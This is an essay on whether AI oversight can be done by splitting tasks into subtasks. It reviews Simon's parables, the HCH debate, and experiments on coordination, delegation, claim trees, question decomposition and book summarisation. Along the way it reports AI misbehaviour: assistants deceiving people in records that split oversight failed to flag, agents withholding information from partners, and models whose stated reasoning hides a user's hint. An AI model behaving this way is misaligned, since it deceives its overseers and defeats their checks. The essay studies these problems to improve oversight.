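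### Two watchmakers

When the links are weak enough, splitting can make work much more robust. Simon illustrated this with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers' phone calls. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, which falls apart if he puts it down unfinished. Hora designs his so that ten parts make a stable subassembly, ten of those make a larger one, and ten of the larger ones make a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

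Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus completes a watch he has started with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 times in a million by Simon's figures, and each interruption costs him about 100 parts' worth of work. Hora has 111 assemblies to make for each watch (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself). He completes each attempt with probability 0.99¹⁰, about nine times in ten, and an interruption costs him about five parts' worth of work. Simon multiplied the three ratios to estimate how much longer Tempus takes:

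1/111 × 100/5 × 0.99¹⁰/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4,000

This estimate overstates Hora's advantage by a factor of about two. It counts five parts for every attempt, though the nine in ten attempts that succeed take ten parts. If p is the chance of being interrupted while adding a part, a watchmaker places an average of ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p parts to finish an assembly of n. By that formula, Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long as Hora, which is still enough to ruin him.

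| Chance of interruption per part | Parts Tempus places per watch | Parts Hora places per watch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 |

Hora always has the extra work of joining his subassemblies together. When interruptions happen less than about once every 5,000 parts, this work takes more time than the subassemblies save, and Tempus is faster. So the case for splitting a task depends on how often work fails, and a more reliable worker gains less from splitting.

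Hora's method also relies on his subassemblies staying finished once he puts them down, and on his noticing every interruption at once. An overseer may not have these advantages. A wrong gear that held in place well enough would go into the watch unnoticed.

Another of Simon's examples shows why it matters whether each part of a task can be checked separately. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500. Both safes have the same ten dials, so the saving comes entirely from the click, which allows the burglar to confirm each dial before setting the others. Similarly, splitting a question into ten subquestions helps very little if nobody can tell whether any one answer is right until all ten are in.

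### Why nearly every part has to split

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several technology start-ups, argued in 2022 that oversight by decomposition was a dead end. He said he was deliberately giving a one-sided statement of his intuitions, so the argument is blunter than his considered view.

Wentworth accepts that many problems split well, as they do on production lines and in competitive markets for interchangeable products. But he objects that HCH and similar schemes need someone to find a division that loses nothing crucial at every level of the tree. He thinks a single subproblem that people can't divide could ruin the whole attempt to align an AI system this way.

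Suppose a tree contains 1,000 splits, each with a 99 per cent chance of being sound, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million, the same as Tempus's chance of finishing a watch without interruption in Simon's parable. However, treating this as the tree's chance of success assumes that one bad split spoils the final answer and that nobody notices it on the way. If each worker can recognise a bad split and redo it, the tree works like Hora's shop, and a 1 per cent failure rate adds very little work. Wentworth's argument is therefore strongest for tasks where a bad split looks like a good one, so that the overseer, unlike Tempus, cannot see that the work has failed.

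Wentworth's main evidence that people have no general way to split problems comes from ordinary business. A company owner knows the purpose of a deal but not what a contract can do, and the lawyer doesn't know the business. Wentworth expects an owner who also knows contract law to produce a better contract than the two of them together. He likewise expects a product designer who can code to do better than a designer and an engineer working as a pair. Firms have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, yet he sees no general solution. Splitting is hard because the best fix for one part may lie in another. For example, the cheapest fix for a faulty laser may be to change the software that reads its signal, but an engineer who has only the laser's specification won't think of it.

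Large companies do things no individual could, but they are poor evidence for or against factored cognition. Wentworth points out that a hundred people can match any one person simply by letting one of them do the job, so the test for factored cognition is whether the group can succeed when no member does, or understands, a large share of the work. Most companies let a few people understand a great deal, so their successes don't show that work can be done without such people, nor do their failures show how a tree with careful written questions would perform.

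Wentworth also fears that HCH would favour persuasive messages over true ones. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores the assigned question and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. The worker above decides whether to pass this on. Most such messages are dropped, but the most gripping are passed up and compared at each level with others that have also survived. In a very large tree, the few that reach the top are the ones people are most inclined to repeat, whether or not they are true. This can happen without anyone intending it, since people leave out awkward evidence by reflex, and that also makes a claim more likely to be passed on.

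Suppose, using invented figures, that each worker passes on a dull false message one time in ten and a gripping one nine times in ten. After two levels, 1 per cent of the dull messages and 81 per cent of the gripping ones remain. After six levels, one in a million of the dull messages and about half of the gripping ones remain. Most of the harm comes from depth, so a shallow tree is at much less risk.

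A designer can weaken this selection with facts that don't depend on anyone's judgement. If a worker can run an experiment or look up the figure, being persuasive helps a false answer much less, and Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic about workers who could run experiments. Restricting what workers can send up the tree also helps. A worker who may return only a price per kilometre can't send an urgent plea, though the same limit stops them from pointing out that everybody has forgotten the interest rate.

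### When everybody wants the same thing

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing writer on AI safety, replied that these lessons from companies might not apply to HCH. Employees have different interests and values, even when they mean to help, whereas copies of one person working on one question do not. Firms also limit the number of coordinators because people are expensive, while another copy costs very little. He argued that economic theories of why firms exist and why markets fail depend on participants wanting different things, and that most of the inefficiencies disappear if you assume everyone wants the same thing.

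Wentworth answered that much of the difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which piece of work made the result good or bad. Economists usually treat this as a problem of incentives, because people claim credit they haven't earned. He thinks the missing information matters at least as much. For instance, a price lets a producer know how badly others need a material, which would be useful even if everyone were unselfish. He had also worked in start-ups of about twenty people who mostly shared a goal, and they still had a lot of trouble coordinating.

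In the first months of the covid pandemic, for example, the members of one shared house trusted one another to be honest about their contacts, yet they spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. Most of the negotiating stopped once they agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. Their difficulty had been working out how much an evening out was worth to one person and how much risk it posed to the others, more than any conflict between their aims.

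Dai was not persuaded that this settles much about HCH. In existing institutions everyone has a reason to distort the assignment of credit, so it is hard to know how much of the problem would remain without that reason. Still, he described himself as pretty skeptical of HCH, and objected mainly to Wentworth's confidence.

Dai's claim about what economic theory contains is too strong. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) surveys work on people who share a purpose but still struggle to coordinate, because talking, writing, reading and thinking take time. The oldest branch of this work, team theory, dates from the 1950s. In its model, the world is in some state x. Each team member i sees only a signal yᵢ = ηᵢ(x) and chooses an action aᵢ, and everyone wants to maximise the same payoff ω(x, a₁, …, aₙ). Nobody has a reason to lie or shirk, but the team can still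 do worse than one person who sees all the signals, because the best action for one member may depend on what another has seen.

Adding cheap copies doesn't remove this difficulty, because each worker still has fifteen minutes to read whatever the others send. An extra coordinator can write a better summary, but someone must still decide what to leave out.

Dai has better support on which kind of failure matters more in practice. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015) divides large organisational failures into those where people don't want to act together and those where they don't know how to. Four of the survey's main sections cover incentive problems, and one covers problems of limited knowledge and attention. That one includes merger "culture clashes", in which two firms use incompatible codes and misunderstand each other. But this coverage is weak evidence of how often each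 kind of failure occurs. Garicano and Rayo treat their cases as parables, not as direct evidence of causes. Garicano and Prat also describe the study of cognitive limits as the less developed of the two fields, so the survey may cover more incentive problems because economists have studied them more.

Recent experiments with AI agents test the argument about copies more directly. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to name it. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off without losing points, but the two have never agreed what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees them a net gain of 5.

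The agents did worse when the prompt told them they were playing with an identical copy, even though copies should do better, since they ought to find the same meaning natural and could then collect all 10 points. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, went from removing the wall about 75 per cent of the time to about 5 per cent. The rest of the time it switched the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the signal meant nothing. Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched the light on for a cat, and it coordinated well with itself. Being identical therefore helps only when the shared habit is consistent, and a model may wrongly assume its own habit is. Stronger models don't reliably do better. More reasoning improved the choices of Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than GPT-5.2.

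The game forbids conversation, while a tree of questions and answers allows it, but agents that can talk also have trouble working together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two coding agents running on the same model two compatible features to add to the same program. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair succeeded about a quarter of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. The agents failed to do what they had said they would and misjudged what their partner was doing. Exchanging messages reduced conflicts in the merged code but didn't raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues had chosen features that touch the same code, so the two jobs were strongly linked, and the result doesn't show that agents fail at loosely linked work.

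Telling agents to pursue a common goal also doesn't always make them do so. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), each agent held information that others needed and could send it without losing anything by doing so. All the agents were told to maximise the group's result. Those running on some models reached about 80 per cent of the best possible score, while those running on others stayed below 20 per cent, partly because they withheld or delayed information their partners asked for.

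These results support Wentworth's narrower point that shared aims and identical workers don't make coordination easy, but they don't establish his larger conclusion that decomposition can't work. In the same discussion, he accepted the argument that a designer can work out an elaborate set of rules for cooperating once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee separately. Hayler and colleagues found some support for this. When they gave all the agents the same written principles for coordinating, the agents consistently took the safe 5 points in the cat and dog game. So a defender of HCH would do better to rely on well-tested rules than on the copies being identical, though the rules would still have to fit the task.

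### An experiment in delegating subtasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether a model can split a task and hand the difficult parts to people. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering factual research, reading, reasoning, expert knowledge and deception detection. GPT-5-mini answered each question twenty times, and 420 people recruited online also answered them, with at least three people per question. The team tried splitting only on the 191 questions where the model was least confident. They kept 122 of these for testing and used the rest to tune their methods.

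The procedure went like this:

1. GPT-5-mini split the question into subtasks, answered each of them, and gave its confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The system marked any subtask with confidence below 0.8 as needing a person.
3. A participant saw the original question and the full list of subtasks with the model's proposed answers. The participant had to answer the marked subtasks and could comment on or override the rest.
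4. GPT-5-mini combined all the answers into a final one in a single step.

Each question had about nine subtasks on average, and people were given 20 per cent of them. This version had 59 participants. In a version without splitting, other participants saw the whole question with the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. The table gives the number of questions answered correctly by majority vote in each version.

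| Type of question | Number | People alone | Model alone | Split into subtasks | Whole question with model's two best answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual research (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Reading long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
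| Detecting deception (three sources) | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 | 13 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 | 47 |

Splitting came last overall only because it failed completely on the deception questions. On the other 105 questions, it did about as well as the alternatives, getting 36 right compared with 34 for people alone and 32 for the model alone. A designer who saw only the total would mistake this failure on one kind of question for mild harm across all of them.

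The factual research questions are the best evidence for this approach. Each question chains several facts together, such as who held an office in the year that two other things happened. Each link is a separate search, and a person can look up the fact and know that it is right, which is something like the click of Simon's safe. The model often had low confidence in single links, and almost half of the subtasks went to people. This is how delegation should work, although the model and people together answered only two more of the twenty questions than people alone.

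Delegation contributed less to the gains on the other two sources. On the long stories, splitting beat people alone by 25 percentage points but only equalled the model alone. Just 0.5 per cent of the subtasks went to people, so in effect the model was doing the reading. Xu and colleagues suggest that the subtasks helped by directing attention to the relevant passages, but the scores fit equally well with the model replacing the reader. On the very hard expert questions, splitting produced two right answers out of eleven, a gain of 18 points over a baseline of zero. Showing people the whole question with two suggested answers gained just as much.

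Splitting graduate-level science questions into subtasks produced one right answer out of twelve, on a chemical synthesis that proceeds one reagent after another. Most of the other questions required the solver to satisfy several expert constraints at once, such as reading a spectrum while working out a molecule's symmetry. On some of them, the model answered every subtask with at least 0.9 confidence, sent none to a person, and combined its answers into a wrong one that no later step could catch. The unaided participants got six out of twelve right, which may overstate their ability because the right answer was always listed first, but the model working alone also got more than one right.

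Splitting a task can leave out the hard part, as happened in some of the reasoning puzzles. In logic puzzles, the model translated each character's statement into formal logic with complete confidence. But it made no subtask for working out which statements could be true together, so this had to be done unaided when the subtask answers were combined.

### The question that no subtask asked

In the deception questions, participants read a record of an AI assistant at work and had to decide whether its behaviour was suspicious. The split version got all seventeen wrong, while people alone got nine right and the model alone got fourteen. Splitting the task did much worse than either, though Xu and colleagues describe the result in their introduction as no gain.

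A reading of the subtasks showed that the model had split the subject of the conversation instead of the question about it. It turned a tutoring session that touched on gardening into ten subtasks about gardening, and a record of office work into fourteen about spreadsheets and payments. The model could answer these easily, so it seldom asked for help, and people received only 2 to 4 per cent of the subtasks on two of the three sources. On the third, some subtasks checked a false claim, but none checked whether the assistant was deceiving anyone.

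A score of zero is odd for a yes-or-no question. About a third of the records in the full collection were innocent, so answering "not suspicious" every time would normally get some right. Perhaps all seventeen of these records were deceptive, or perhaps the combined answers discussed gardening and spreadsheets without reaching a verdict.

As in the tram example, an overseer who checked the answers one by one would have found little to correct. The participants could see the original question, but the interface was set up for answering subtasks, not for judging whether they were the right ones. Sending work to people according to the model's confidence made things worse. On the deception questions, the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did not indicate where a person was needed.

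Xu and colleagues propose having a program identify the type of task first, and then splitting deception questions with a prompt to check whether the assistant's behaviour in each section fits its stated goal. This would probably have helped in their experiment, where the type of every question was known in advance. But someone overseeing a system in use may be reading what looks like an ordinary record of office work, and would have to suspect deception before choosing the prompt meant to find it. Xu and colleagues also suggest showing people the whole conversation with the suspicious passages highlighted, which avoids this problem because the record isn't split.

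Individual sources contributed far too few questions for precise estimates. One source of deception questions contributed only four, and most of the others contributed between six and twenty. The participants were lay people, so they were unlikely to be able to supply missing expertise in chemistry. The team tested one way of splitting tasks with one small model from 2025, on questions chosen because that model was unsure of them. A stronger model might well write better subtasks. The explanation for the deception failure deserves more weight than the scores, because anyone can check it by reading the subtasks.

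### Signs that a task should stay whole

Before any work starts, a designer can check whether the subtasks still reflect the original question by showing them to someone who hasn't seen it and asking that person to guess what it was. If the guess is wrong, the task needs to be split differently or not split at all. Someone reading the gardening subtasks would never have guessed that the question was whether the assistant was honest.

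It is harder to tell in advance how strongly the parts depend on one another, but old cases can help. One way to estimate this is to take a few completed cases, change the answer to one part, and count how many other parts then need different answers. The count is a rough measure of Simon's ε. If most changes stay within one branch, the split is probably sound. If each change spreads through half the tree, isolated workers will be relying on premises that other workers' answers keep changing. This test can reveal only the links between parts that someone has listed, so it would not have revealed the missing interest rate.

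A task whose parts interact often may still be suitable for splitting if those interactions are predictable. Garicano and Prat describe a model by the economist Jacques Crémer in which a firm must fix the transfers between its divisions before it knows each unit's costs, while units in the same division can adjust afterwards. The best grouping is the one that makes transfers between divisions vary least. By this rule, the longwall mines divided the work in a bad place, because what the cutting shift left for the fillers varied from day to day. An overseer can apply the same rule by asking whether the form and rough content of each answer are known before the work begins. They are known for a price per kilometre but not for "anything unusual about the contract", and whoever looks for the latter should probably also have the rest of the contract.

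Some considerations affect nearly every part of a task, as consumption does in Simon's economy. Honesty is often one, and so is any assumption about how to weigh the present against the future. Assigning such a consideration to one branch hides it from workers on the others. Repeating it in every subtask can work if each worker can judge it from a fragment, but a pattern of deception may be visible only across the whole record. In that case, at least one reviewer has to read all of it.

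Another bad sign is a part that nobody can check by itself. The subtasks of a fuzzy task may be just as fuzzy as the original, in which case splitting it creates more disputed judgements and settles none of them. Splitting is also risky in fields where answers must satisfy several constraints at once, as with the chemistry questions, because each partial answer can look right until somebody tries to combine it with the others.

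Finally, a single worker may already be able to do the whole task, in which case splitting it gains little. On a set of school arithmetic problems, *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compared a model that planned subtasks and then carried them out with the same model reasoning straight through. The model got 92.3 per cent right when it split the problems and 93.2 per cent when it didn't, and splitting used about six times as much text. As models improve, they will be able to do more tasks without splitting them, even if no person can check the results unaided.

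Most large tasks have both parts that can be split and parts that can't. For the transit plan, a city could reasonably have many workers collect the costs and route lengths, and give the interest rate, the risks and the final comparison to one person who has several days instead of fifteen minutes.

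## Deciding how much context each worker sees

Even a simple task like finding out what a tram costs per kilometre needs some context. A worker who doesn't know what the figure is for can't tell whether to count the vehicles or leave out cities that had to dig tunnels. The designer could attach the whole transit plan, but then the worker may spend most of the fifteen minutes reading it, and may also learn that the mayor wants the tram, which could bias the answer. Experiments with people and with AI models have found that too little context and too much can both do harm.

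### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment called Relay with Owain Evans and the team at Ought from September to November 2018. Each programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes, then handed it to another who had seen none of the earlier work. The programmers shared a notes document and a code editor. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematical insight and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. A relay ended when someone computed an answer that the website accepted.

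The 103 volunteers worked a total of 48 hours, starting 40 problems and solving four. The organisers thought one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, that player would have finished 32 problems in that time.

This comparison is unfair to the relay, though. Forty-eight hours is 288 turns, or about seven per problem, and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five players. Many relays stopped before the players had put in as much time as one person might have needed. The organisers also didn't give the same problems to similar programmers working alone, which a rigorous comparison would require. They concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient on puzzles like these, and thought players might improve with practice.

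Unlike the isolated workers in HCH, relay players could all see the original problem and everything their predecessors had written, but they had very little time to take it in. One player remembered opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes. This player got furthest when someone had already set out a small job that made sense by itself. On one problem about prime numbers, for example, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do without understanding the rest of the problem.

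The players soon began marking their contributions with square brackets and strikethroughs so that later players could decide what to skip. When the document for one problem became a mess, some players spent their turns tidying it and writing out next steps. This left less time for writing code, but ten pages of unsorted notes would have taken up the next worker's time instead.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. The task was to count the numbers below a certain size that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. The players' program used true-or-false flags to record which digits had appeared so far in a number, but one line wrongly set the flag for the first digit to false. The program would therefore reject 9876543210, which meets both conditions, because its only 9 comes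 first and would never be marked as used. The faulty line was still there when the last player finished, and the organisers think it probably contributed to the failure.

Every player after the bug appeared could have read that line, but seeing that it was wrong required understanding both the puzzle and how the program used its flags, which was hard to do in ten minutes. A note listing one number the program should accept would have let any later player discover in seconds that something was wrong.

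### Judges who saw one step of an argument

Ought tested isolation more directly in an experiment published in January 2020. The experiment was also closer to oversight, because participants judged other people's arguments instead of solving problems themselves.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true, or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a "claim tree" of subclaims and quotations supporting the claim, even if it was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations to undermine each step.

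The judges never saw the review. Some saw a subclaim with quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim, its subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true.

Ought made three versions of each tree. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations. At depth 2, they also saw a layer of subclaims between the claim and the quotations, and these trees had about four steps on average. The analysis covers 2,722 judgements of 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones.

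Turning these judgements into verdicts required two settings. The first was which percentile of the judges' estimates to use as a step's score. If four judges put a step at 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent. A low percentile lets one doubtful judge pull the score down, while the 50th is the median. The second setting was the threshold the score had to exceed for the step to pass. A claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed.

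| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | Accuracy | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (best settings) | 72nd | 59% | 0.55 | 8% | 100% |
| 1 (best settings) | 30th | 69% | 0.65 | 36% | 82% |
| 2 (best settings) | 1st | 23% | 0.69 | 42% | 91% |
| 2 | 1st | 29% | 0.67 | 38% | 90% |
| 2 | 25th | 50% | 0.59 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 50th | 75% | 0.55 | 25% | 60% |

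The researchers chose the "best settings" for each depth after seeing the data. They looked for settings that accepted the most true claims while ensuring that more than 80 per cent of the accepted claims were true.

Accuracy rises with depth in the first three rows, as supporters of factored cognition would hope. But the judges at depth 0 had no evidence, and their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims. Fitting the settings afterwards still gave an accuracy of 0.55, slightly above the 0.51 from rejecting every claim. At depth 2, the same judgements give accuracies from 0.55 to 0.69, depending on the settings. The gap between depths 1 and 2 is about two trees, and Ought did not claim it was significant.

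The best setting at depth 2 scored each step using nearly the lowest of the judges' estimates. A typical tree had about 32 judgements, so one very doubtful judge could cause a claim to be rejected. This setting rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. It worked against false claims because most judges were too trusting, and the average estimate was above 50 per cent for most steps even when the claim was false. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Taking several opinions can reduce the effect of individual mistakes, but it can't supply evidence that none of the judges saw.

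Ought listed several flaws in its own design. The same expert chose the claim and built the tree, under instructions to pick claims that suited a depth-2 argument. These experts were employees who knew the experiment's purpose. Some judges at depth 2 could also read more text than those at depth 1.

No group of judges read a whole depth-2 tree at once, so we can't tell from the results how much of the trouble came from seeing only one step and how much came from seeing short quotations instead of the review.

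### A quotation that supports a claim until someone reads on

One false claim, in simplified form, was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with two quotations from the review, which describe the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as one about "slumming brats". A judge who sees only these quotations could reasonably think the activists were teenagers. But other parts of the review make clear that the reviewer was calling immature adults kids and brats. For instance, one of the activists is a college graduate.

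Ought found many claims that were more than 60 per cent likely to be true given only the quotations from a review, but less than 10 per cent likely given the full text. A judge who saw only the quotations and answered 60 per cent had made a reasonable estimate from the evidence shown.

The second expert was supposed to prevent this by quoting something that cancelled the first impression, but could quote only 200 characters from a review that might run to 5,000. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant clues were scattered across the review.

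Scattered clues are a problem because no single quotation can make the judge as confident as a reader of the whole review. To bring the probability down from 60 per cent (odds of 3 to 2) to 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9), the rest of the review has to shift the odds by a factor of at least 13.5. Suppose, with invented figures, that it does this through five separate hints, each 1.7 times as likely to appear if the activists are adults. All five together bring the probability to just under 10 per cent. If the rebuttal has room for only one, the judge ends up at 47 per cent.

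It is even harder to show with quotations that evidence is missing. Another false claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Together they seem to establish the claim, but none of them tied the excitement to the politics. The reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. To notice the gap, a judge had to look for what was missing from a list of plausible statements. The second expert had seen the whole review but could reply only with quotations, and a review doesn't normally state what the reviewer was not glad about.

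Ought examined nine false claims that passed and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight. It proposed letting the second expert answer in their own words, supported by quotations, but had not tested this.

Some true claims failed for the same reason. One review praised a film in a long paragraph describing the small cruelties its heroine suffers until she snaps. The paragraph is admiring as a whole, but no single sentence says much about the film's quality, so an expert arguing that the reviewer liked the film had little to quote.

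### Small tasks that people did better

In some experiments, people made fewer mistakes when they saw less at a time. Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015), in *Break It Down*, gave 110 people one of three jobs, each in a whole version and a split version:

- **Arithmetic:** adding up ten prices on a receipt, or seeing one price at a time and adding it to a running total.
- **Sorting:** putting seven lines of numbers in order by how many odd numbers each contained, or comparing the lines in pairs while a program worked out the order.
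- **Transcription:** typing out about 30 seconds of an audiobook, or doing so in five short clips cut at natural pauses.

The participants made significantly fewer errors with the split versions, and 77 per cent preferred them. The split versions took longer overall, except in transcription, where people tended to stop and start the whole recording anyway. There was weaker evidence that interruptions slowed people down less when the work was in small pieces.

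Cheng and colleagues suggest that the split format helped because people had to write down intermediate results they would otherwise have kept in their heads. In the arithmetic task, the running total is all a worker needs from the earlier steps, so hiding the first six prices from someone adding the seventh does no harm. A film review can't be summarized this way, because the judge can't know in advance which details will matter to the claim.

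The experiment is limited evidence for dividing oversight. A single participant did all the parts of each task in a row, so nobody had to understand a stranger's work. The researchers also chose tasks with clear right answers and an obvious way to split them, and noted that many complex tasks have no such obvious structure. Relay players had to find a structure as they went.

### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

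Isolation can also keep a worker from learning things that would bias the answer. AI models often write out step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Overseers want this reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, but it often isn't. For example, a model may pick an answer because the user hinted at it, then write a plausible argument that never mentions the hint.

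*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting the question helps. The model first lists subquestions. It then answers each one in a fresh context that contains only that subquestion, puts the answers into any later subquestions that depend on them, and continues until it can answer the original question. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, it answers separate subquestions about when each band formed and gets 1996 and 2004. If the user has suggested that Paramore came first, the contexts for those subquestions don't include the suggestion.

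The researchers tested a model related to Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They compared this method with ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote and answered subquestions in a single context.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after a planted mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
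| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer, in percentage points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The middle column helps separate the effect of splitting from the effect of isolation. When the researchers planted a mistake in the reasoning, the model changed its answer much more often if it had used subquestions, which suggests it was relying on what it had written. Most of that gain appeared even in a single context, so it came mainly from the question-and-answer format. Isolation made the model more resistant to the user's suggestion. Subquestions in one context did worse than an ordinary chain of thought on this test, while separate contexts cut the loss by more than half.

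Isolation lowered accuracy by about four points on ordinary questions. If the losses in the last row are measured from the accuracies in the first, separate contexts give about 73 per cent correct answers when every question carries a wrong suggestion, against 65 for a chain of thought. On that assumption, the two methods would be equally accurate if about a third of questions carried a wrong suggestion. Most users probably mislead a model less often than that, but an overseer checking work by a system that may be seeking approval has more reason to expect slanted context.

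The benefit of separate contexts depended on the kind of bias. In another test, the correct choice in every worked example in the prompt was "A". This hardly affected any of the methods that wrote out reasoning, so separate contexts had little bias to reduce. Even with separate contexts, a user's suggestion lowered the model's score by nine points, because the suggestion was still in its context when it chose the subquestions and when it combined the answers.

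Radhakrishnan and colleagues read the transcripts and found a likely reason for some of the lost accuracy. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the original question. When it got no useful answer to a subquestion, it might repeat it instead of adding the missing information.

Checking a model's reasoning step by step reveals little about its answer unless the model relies on the steps it states, so this reliance is useful to an overseer. But it also means that an undetected error in a subanswer is likely to do more damage. A planted mistake changed a third of the answers under the isolated method, compared with a tenth under the ordinary one.

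### What summaries of books left out

In the best-known attempt to train a model through divided oversight, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had a version of GPT-3 summarise whole novels. Models at the time could read only a few pages at once. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, until it had a summary of the whole book. People who had not read the book trained the model by writing and comparing summaries at each level. This was over 50 times quicker than having them read the book, which took more than twelve hours.

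The summaries were impressive for the time but much worse than those written by humans. People who had read the books gave just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7. Many summaries read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president.

Some errors came directly from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The model had only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes it clear that this is an invitation to dance. Other losses were harder to see. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, by which time the model has already left it out. Resentment between two characters may build through dozens of small remarks, each too minor to include in its passage's summary. A summariser higher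 up the tree can't recover any of this, because it sees only the summaries below.

The checkers lacked the same context, because Wu and colleagues told them to judge each summary only against the text the model had received. A checker reading that passage of *Pride and Prejudice* might well have approved the proposal. Errors also built up from level to level, and the summaries of whole books scored much lower than those for any of the separate tasks. The researchers thought it might have helped to let checkers consult the original when their material was confusing or contradictory, but they didn't try this, partly because the models couldn't read enough text.

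The researchers did find two kinds of context that helped: summaries of what came earlier in the book, which they gave to the model with each new passage, and the purpose of the work. They tested the second in a small trial with 100 questions about books and films. Ordinary summaries contained clearly correct answers to 10 of them. The researchers then put the question into every subtask, asking the model to answer it or else to summarise whatever was relevant. This addition raised the number to 29, because the workers at the bottom could then keep the relevant details. However, the researchers judged the answers themselves, and the method took a lot of computation because each question required a new pass through the entire book.

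Many current models can read a whole novel at once, so nobody needs this tree for novels any more. The problem remains for anything too long to read at once, such as a year of an AI system's activity logs.

### Isolation in newer models

Systems since 2025 have mostly kept the small contexts but stopped relying on fixed summaries. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long text outside the model, which can search it, cut out pieces and call itself on them. If a detail matters later, the model can look it up in the original text. Compaction, by contrast, replaces a long text with a model-written summary to save space. With GPT-5, the recursive method beat compaction by a median of 26 per cent across the tasks tested. It also handled texts more than ten times longer than the model could read at once.

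Each call in such a system may still receive very little context. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a design in which the model opens a separate context for a subproblem, sees only that context while it works, and returns only the answer. The question must therefore include whatever the model needs from the larger problem.

There is now better evidence that extra context does harm, even when it is plainly irrelevant. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) gave five models the same problems in several settings, including alone, after a long stretch of Shakespeare, and paired with a second, unrelated problem. On 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, every model did best with the problem alone. Pairing problems lowered scores by 10 to 20 percentage points, and adding the Shakespeare lowered them by 2 to 10.

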